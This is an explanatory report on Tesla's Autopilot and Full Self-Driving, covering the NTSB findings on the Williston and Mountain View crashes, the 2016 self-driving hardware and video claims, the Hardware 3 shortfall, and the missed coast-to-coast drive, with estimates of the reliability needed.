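On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot hit a truck that was turning left across a divided highway near Williston, Florida. The car was travelling at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. It passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died.

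The NTSB found no sign that the car had detected the truck. The car didn't slow down, sound a warning or apply its emergency brakes, because Tesla had not designed the system to recognise traffic crossing its path. None of the manufacturers that regulators contacted had designed emergency braking for that situation either. When regulators tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, the Mercedes did no better at braking for crossing vehicles.

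The driver did nothing to avoid the truck, although investigators calculated that he could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see it. He had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, or about 1 percent. It showed him seven visual warnings, six of which were followed by a chime. Each time, he responded as the system required and Autopilot stayed on. Investigators could not determine what had distracted him.

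The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. Board member Christopher Hart added that few owners read the manual and that the name "Autopilot" might lead people to think they didn't need to pay attention.

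The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had closed its own inquiry in January 2017 without finding a defect. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) puts the number of cars covered at 43,781. The two agencies agreed on most of the facts, but NHTSA looked for whether the systems
had failed to perform as designed, while the NTSB also asked whether the design kept drivers engaged. In June 2016, a month after the crash, Musk called autonomous driving "basically solved".

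### The crash at Mountain View

The second fatal crash happened on a freeway, the kind of road Tesla recommended for automatic steering. On 23 March 2018, a 2017 Model X was heading south on US 101 in Mountain View, California, in a lane beside a left-hand exit. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, Autopilot steered the car left into the paved wedge between the exit and the main road. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver died in hospital.

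The driver had been playing a game on his phone, the Associated Press reported. The NTSB concluded that the crash probably happened because Autopilot's limitations led it to steer the car into the wedge and the driver did not respond. It attributed his lack of response to distraction, probably by the game, and overreliance on Autopilot. It again listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. The crash cushion in front of the barrier was already damaged and no longer worked, which made the driver's injuries worse.

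The car at Mountain View steered into a hazard, rather than failing to react to one as the car at Williston had. It almost certainly had the hardware that Tesla had described as sufficient for full self-driving. That same month, Musk forecast that self-driving would cover all modes of driving by the end of 2019.

In *Tesla autopilot coupled with cell phone distraction caused fatal crash, says NTSB*, Beene and Levin (2020) reported strong criticism of Tesla for not doing enough to prevent misuse. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said at a hearing that anyone with a partially automated car does "not own a self-driving car" and cannot read, text or play games in it.

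### Why the crashes give no crash rate

One well-documented crash is enough to prove that Autopilot can fail in a particular way, but calculating how often it fails requires a count of all the crashes with Autopilot on and the miles driven with it on. Judging whether Autopilot made driving safer also requires a comparison with people driving similar cars on similar roads. The NTSB concluded that nobody could determine the safety effects of systems like Autopilot without reliable mileage figures, and recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report them, along with crashes and other incidents.

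Even with accurate mileage, a small number of fatal crashes can't give a precise rate. If Williston had been the only fatal crash in 300 million miles on Autopilot, and crashes occurred independently at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about one fatal crash per 54 million miles to one per 12 billion. Autopilot miles also came largely from highways, where fatal crashes are less frequent per mile than on other roads.

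Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety statistics for FSD (Supervised), still has part of this problem. It separates the data by type of road, but Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for traffic, weather or time of day.

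## The October 2016 promises: self-driving hardware and the coast-to-coast drive

On 19 October 2016 Tesla announced that every car leaving its factory had the hardware it needed to drive itself. On a conference call that day, Musk said Tesla aimed to send a car from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching it. The hardware claim was about cars already on sale, but nobody could check it until Tesla had written the software.

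The announcement, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet*, lists eight cameras covering all directions, with a range of up to 250 metres. Twelve ultrasonic sensors had nearly twice the range of the old ones, and a forward radar could detect objects through rain, fog, dust and even the car ahead. A new computer ran Tesla's own neural network. Tesla wrote that the sensors and computer together would allow full self-driving "at a safety level substantially greater than that of a human driver".

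On the call, Musk said the cars had the hardware for Level 5. He was "pretty confident" that the system would be twice as safe as a person, and the long-term goal was ten times as safe, according to *Tesla Full Self-Driving reveal, 5 years on* (Brown, 2021). *Tesla Says All New Cars Now Have Full Self-Driving Tech* (Fehrenbacher, 2016) quotes his caveat that it would take "some time" to validate the software and get regulatory approval.

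That caveat covers late software but not a computer too weak to run it. Tesla also could not have measured the safety level, because safety depends on the hardware and software together and most of the software did not exist.

Buyers could pay $3,000 for Full Self-Driving on top of $5,000 for a package called Enhanced Autopilot. Tesla said on its order page that the option would enable self-driving "in almost all circumstances", on short and long trips, without any action by the person in the driver's seat. At chargers with an automatic connector, buyers would not have to plug the car in. Tesla also warned on the page that the features depended on extensive validation and on regulators, and that it could not know exactly when each would arrive, but it did not warn buyers that their cars might never be able to drive themselves.

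Brown recalls that Jessica Caldwell, an analyst at the car-shopping site Edmunds, called the option a "vanity purchase" at the time and expected the car to be obsolete almost as soon as the feature was switched on.

### The video and the deposition

In October 2016, Tesla also released a video of a Model X driving on side streets, on a highway and through a parking lot while the man in the driver's seat doesn't touch the wheel. The opening caption reads, in part, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Musk tweeted that the car drove with "no human input at all".

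Ashok Elluswamy, then Tesla's director of Autopilot software, explained under oath in July 2022 how the company had made it. A lawyer for the family of the driver killed at Mountain View was questioning him in their lawsuit against Tesla. Claims Journal, drawing on a Reuters report of the transcript, gives the main points:

- Musk had asked for a demonstration of what the system could do.
- The car followed a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto, using a 3D map of it.
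- Drivers took over during test runs.
- A test car crashed into a fence in Tesla's parking lot while the team was trying to show it parking with no driver.

Elluswamy said the aim was to show "what was possible to build into the system", rather than what customers could use in 2016. The New York Times had already reported the mapping and the crash in a 2021 article based on anonymous sources, but his testimony is stronger evidence because he was a senior Tesla engineer with no obvious reason to make the company look worse. His account is also consistent with Tesla's California filing, in which test drivers took over about once every three miles, mostly that same month.

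Companies often film their best take, and the car may well have driven all of that take itself. But the caption and the tweet were in the present tense, and Tesla didn't disclose the map or the failed runs. Carpenter (2023), in *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?*, called the video "misleading at best". The video is also weak evidence for the hardware claim, since one clean run on a mapped route doesn't show that the same computer could handle roads it had no map of.

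### Hardware 2: the computer and the sensors

Tesla replaced the computer first. In the spring of 2019 it began building cars with a new one, Hardware 3, and it offered to install it for free in the older cars of customers who had bought FSD. Tesla said Hardware 3 could process 21 times as many camera frames per second as the old computer.

A car that needed a new computer did not already have all the hardware for full self-driving. The best defence of the 2016 claim is that Tesla had designed the computer to be replaceable and upgraded it free for owners who had paid for the feature, but the upgrade did not make the cars self-driving. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Guidehouse Insights, told Brown in 2021 that Tesla had already upgraded the computer twice and would probably have to do so again "just to reach viable L4". He called the original statement a lie, but the evidence here doesn't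 show that Musk knew it was false. In 2016 nobody knew how much computing power full self-driving would take, so Musk could reasonably have said he hoped the computer was enough, but he stated it as fact.

The sensors are harder to judge. Tesla later stopped fitting radar and ultrasonic sensors to its new cars, which implies that it now thinks the 2016 cars had more kinds of sensor than they needed. Its driverless taxis show that cameras can be sufficient in some places, but their cameras are newer and sharper than those in a 2016 car. In April 2026, Musk proposed refitting Hardware 3 cars with new cameras as well as a new computer, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla*. That suggests Tesla didn't want to rely on the old cameras, though it may only have been simpler to fit a matching set.

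Musk's claim about the computer was false under the scoring rule used for his other predictions. His claim about the sensors cannot be scored because nobody has shown whether the 2016 cameras would be good enough with a much faster computer.

### Hardware 3, from "painful" upgrades to a discount

Tesla gave the same assurance about Hardware 3, which went into about four million cars. In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would have to upgrade the computers of Hardware 3 owners who had bought FSD, and that this would be "painful and difficult". By the end of that year Tesla had a smaller plan, telling investors it would make "v14 Lite", a reduced version of the software already in newer cars, for the older ones, as Electrek (2025) reported. Tesla also dropped its wording about all cars having self-driving hardware from its shareholder letter for the third quarter of 2025, according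 to Electrek (2026).

Musk was blunter in April 2026, when he told investors that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD" and named memory bandwidth as the bottleneck. He proposed small factories in major cities to refit the cars. By July, the chip that might have been used was not yet in production, and Musk said it would go first into Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. Lambert noted that neither Tesla nor any analyst mentioned a retrofit on the October earnings call. Tesla also canceled another planned chip, AI4.5, according to two people cited in The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles*. Some had considered it the most likely replacement board.

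Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can fetch data from memory. It matters because a neural network consists largely of stored numbers, called weights, which the processor has to read each time it analyses a new set of camera images. A computer that reads every weight 20 times a second can run a network of at most 1.4 gigabytes if its bandwidth is 28 gigabytes per second, or 11.2 gigabytes if its bandwidth is 224 gigabytes per second. Engineers can shrink a network to fit, but this usually makes it less accurate.

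Those two bandwidths are the estimates for Hardware 3 and AI4 in WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026), a German report on the shareholder meeting of 3 December 2026. Musk told the meeting that a fault in a controller licensed from another company cut Hardware 3's effective bandwidth to an eighth of AI4's, instead of the roughly one third Tesla had intended. According to Schock's *Tesla HW3* (2026), another German account, Musk called this a fundamental limitation.

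The fault may explain part of the shortfall, but it has no bearing on what Tesla promised buyers in 2016, because it affected a computer introduced in 2019. Even without the fault, Hardware 3 would have had less than a third of AI4's bandwidth, and customers' AI4 cars still need supervision. Musk did not say when Tesla discovered the fault. If Tesla knew years ago, it was selling FSD for cars that it had reason to think could never drive unsupervised.

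At the meeting, a shareholder asked whether Hardware 3 owners could move their FSD purchase to a new car and get a discount on the car. Musk agreed but gave no amount, start date or conditions. Hale (2026), in *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners*, describes this as a one-word answer and notes that Tesla's web page still listed the transfer programme as ended on 31 March. Tesla announced no retrofit at the meeting. The offer would help only the estimated 300,000 Hardware 3 owners who bought FSD, and only if they buy another Tesla.

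More than 9,500 owners from 42 countries have joined a campaign based in the Netherlands that is preparing legal action. They want refunds for FSD and compensation for their cars' lost value. WinFuture suggests that the admission could matter legally, because a court may treat a defective part differently from a mistaken estimate of how much computing power the cars would need.

With v14 Lite, a reduced version of the software, Hardware 3 cars can drive most of a trip under supervision, including on city streets, which no Tesla customer's car could do in 2016. Their driver assistance is much better than it was when the owners bought them. But Tesla sold the option as self-driving that needs nothing from the person in the driver's seat, and v14 Lite still leaves that person responsible for the car throughout the trip.

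### The coast-to-coast drive

Musk originally said the demonstration car would drive from Los Angeles to Times Square without anyone having to give it "a single touch, including the charger". A person could presumably sit inside and watch, but could not steer, brake or plug in the car.

At TED in April 2017, Musk said he expected the drive to happen in November or December, from a parking lot in California to one in New York. He also made the goal harder by saying that Tesla would not be limited to one prepared route and could change the destination on the day, for example from New York to Toronto.

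Musk was less sure by August 2017, when he said on an earnings call that he might end up with "egg on my face", but that if Tesla missed the end of the year it would be very close. The year ended without a drive. In February 2018 he admitted that he had missed the target and said Tesla could probably do it in three months, or six at most. There had still been no drive by the August 2018 earnings call, and he set no new date on it. Brown still listed the drive among Musk's missed promises in October 2021.

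One of Musk's two main explanations for the delay was that Tesla had needed to concentrate on producing the Model 3, its first mass-market car. Production was in serious trouble in late 2017, and the company's survival depended on it. But Musk had repeated the promise that August, after Tesla started making the car, so he knew about the competing work. Factory problems might explain a delay of a few months but not one of eight years, since Tesla reached its goal of 5,000 Model 3s in a week at the end of June 2018 and the drive did not follow.

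His other explanation was that Tesla could have done the drive by writing special code for one route, but that this would have been gaming it. That is a respectable reason to refuse and is consistent with what he had promised at TED, but giving it amounted to admitting that the general ability he had promised did not exist. Tesla had been less strict in October 2016, when it filmed a car on a route it had mapped in advance and presented the video as showing a car driving itself.

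Even special code would probably not have been enough. Engineers can map a confusing exit in advance, but they can't know that a truck will drop a ladder there on the day of the drive. A car will meet many such surprises over 2,800 miles.

### How reliable a car would need to be

In a simple model where disengagements occur at random, at a constant average rate, a car that averages *m* miles between them has a probability of e^(−d/m) of completing a trip of *d* miles without one. For an even chance of completing the 2,800-mile coast-to-coast drive without a disengagement, a Tesla would have had to average about 4,000 miles between them (2,800 divided by the natural logarithm of 2).

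| Average miles between disengagements | Chance of 2,800 miles without one |
|---|---|
| 3 | Effectively zero |
| 300 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 6 percent |
| 4,000 | 50 percent |
| 26,600 | 90 percent |

Tesla's test cars averaged about 3 miles between disengagements in 2016. To have an even chance of completing the coast-to-coast drive without one on a single attempt, Tesla had to raise that average more than 1,300-fold in 14 months. Raising it a hundredfold would have left almost no chance.

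The model is crude, and the 2016 figure came from only 550 miles. The model also overstates the difficulty of Tesla's task, though probably not by a factor of a thousand. Most of a cross-country trip is on highways, which are easier to drive than the streets around Palo Alto where Tesla filmed its video, and disengagements cluster at difficult places that a team can learn to avoid.

Tesla could also have repeated the drive until one attempt succeeded. If the car averaged 1,000 miles between disengagements, each attempt would have a 6 percent chance of finishing without one, but ten attempts would have a 47 percent chance of producing at least one such run. A company that films ten drives and publishes the best can make its system look about four times as reliable as it is.

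### The owners' drives of 2025 and 2026

Tesla owners and enthusiasts eventually did most of what Musk had promised. In December 2025 David Moss went from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in a Model 3 and reported that FSD had driven all 2,732 miles without an intervention. In January 2026 Alex Roy, who had set cross-country driving records, travelled with a small team from Los Angeles to New York in a Model S. They reported 3,081 miles, also without an intervention.

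| | The promise | Moss, December 2025 | Roy's team, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Los Angeles to New York | Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach | Los Angeles to New York |
| Who ran it | Tesla | An owner | Enthusiasts |
| Driving controls | No touch | No intervention reported | No intervention reported |
| Charging | No touch | A person plugged in the car | A person plugged in the car |
| Computer | Hardware 2 | AI4 | AI4 |

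A person supervised both cars throughout, ready to take over. Musk's wording allows for that, but not for plugging in the car by hand. Tesla had shown a prototype of a snake-like robotic charger in 2015 but had not installed it at its public charging stations, so these drivers could not avoid plugging in by hand.

The evidence for both drives comes from the participants' own accounts, logs and recordings, and no independent observer oversaw either drive. There is no particular reason to doubt this evidence, but selection bias is a larger problem. Thousands of people were using the software, and a successful crossing was far more likely to make the news than one in which the driver had to take over.

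Roy's drive would not show that the car could do without a driver even if it had been the only attempt. Under the same random model, a car that averaged only about 1,030 miles between interventions would still have a 5 percent chance of driving 3,081 miles without one. At that rate, someone who commutes 50 miles a day would have to step in about once every 20 working days.

The owners went beyond Musk's promise in one respect, because they used production cars and software that Tesla had released to customers, not special code for one route. Musk had promised only a demonstration, which Tesla could have done with a prototype.

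Tesla missed its 31 December 2017 deadline for the promised demonstration. Cars completed the drive under supervision a little over eight years late, on trips that Tesla did not run. They had a computer two generations newer than the one Tesla was selling when Musk made the promise. The demonstration as Musk worded it, which included the charger, has not happened.
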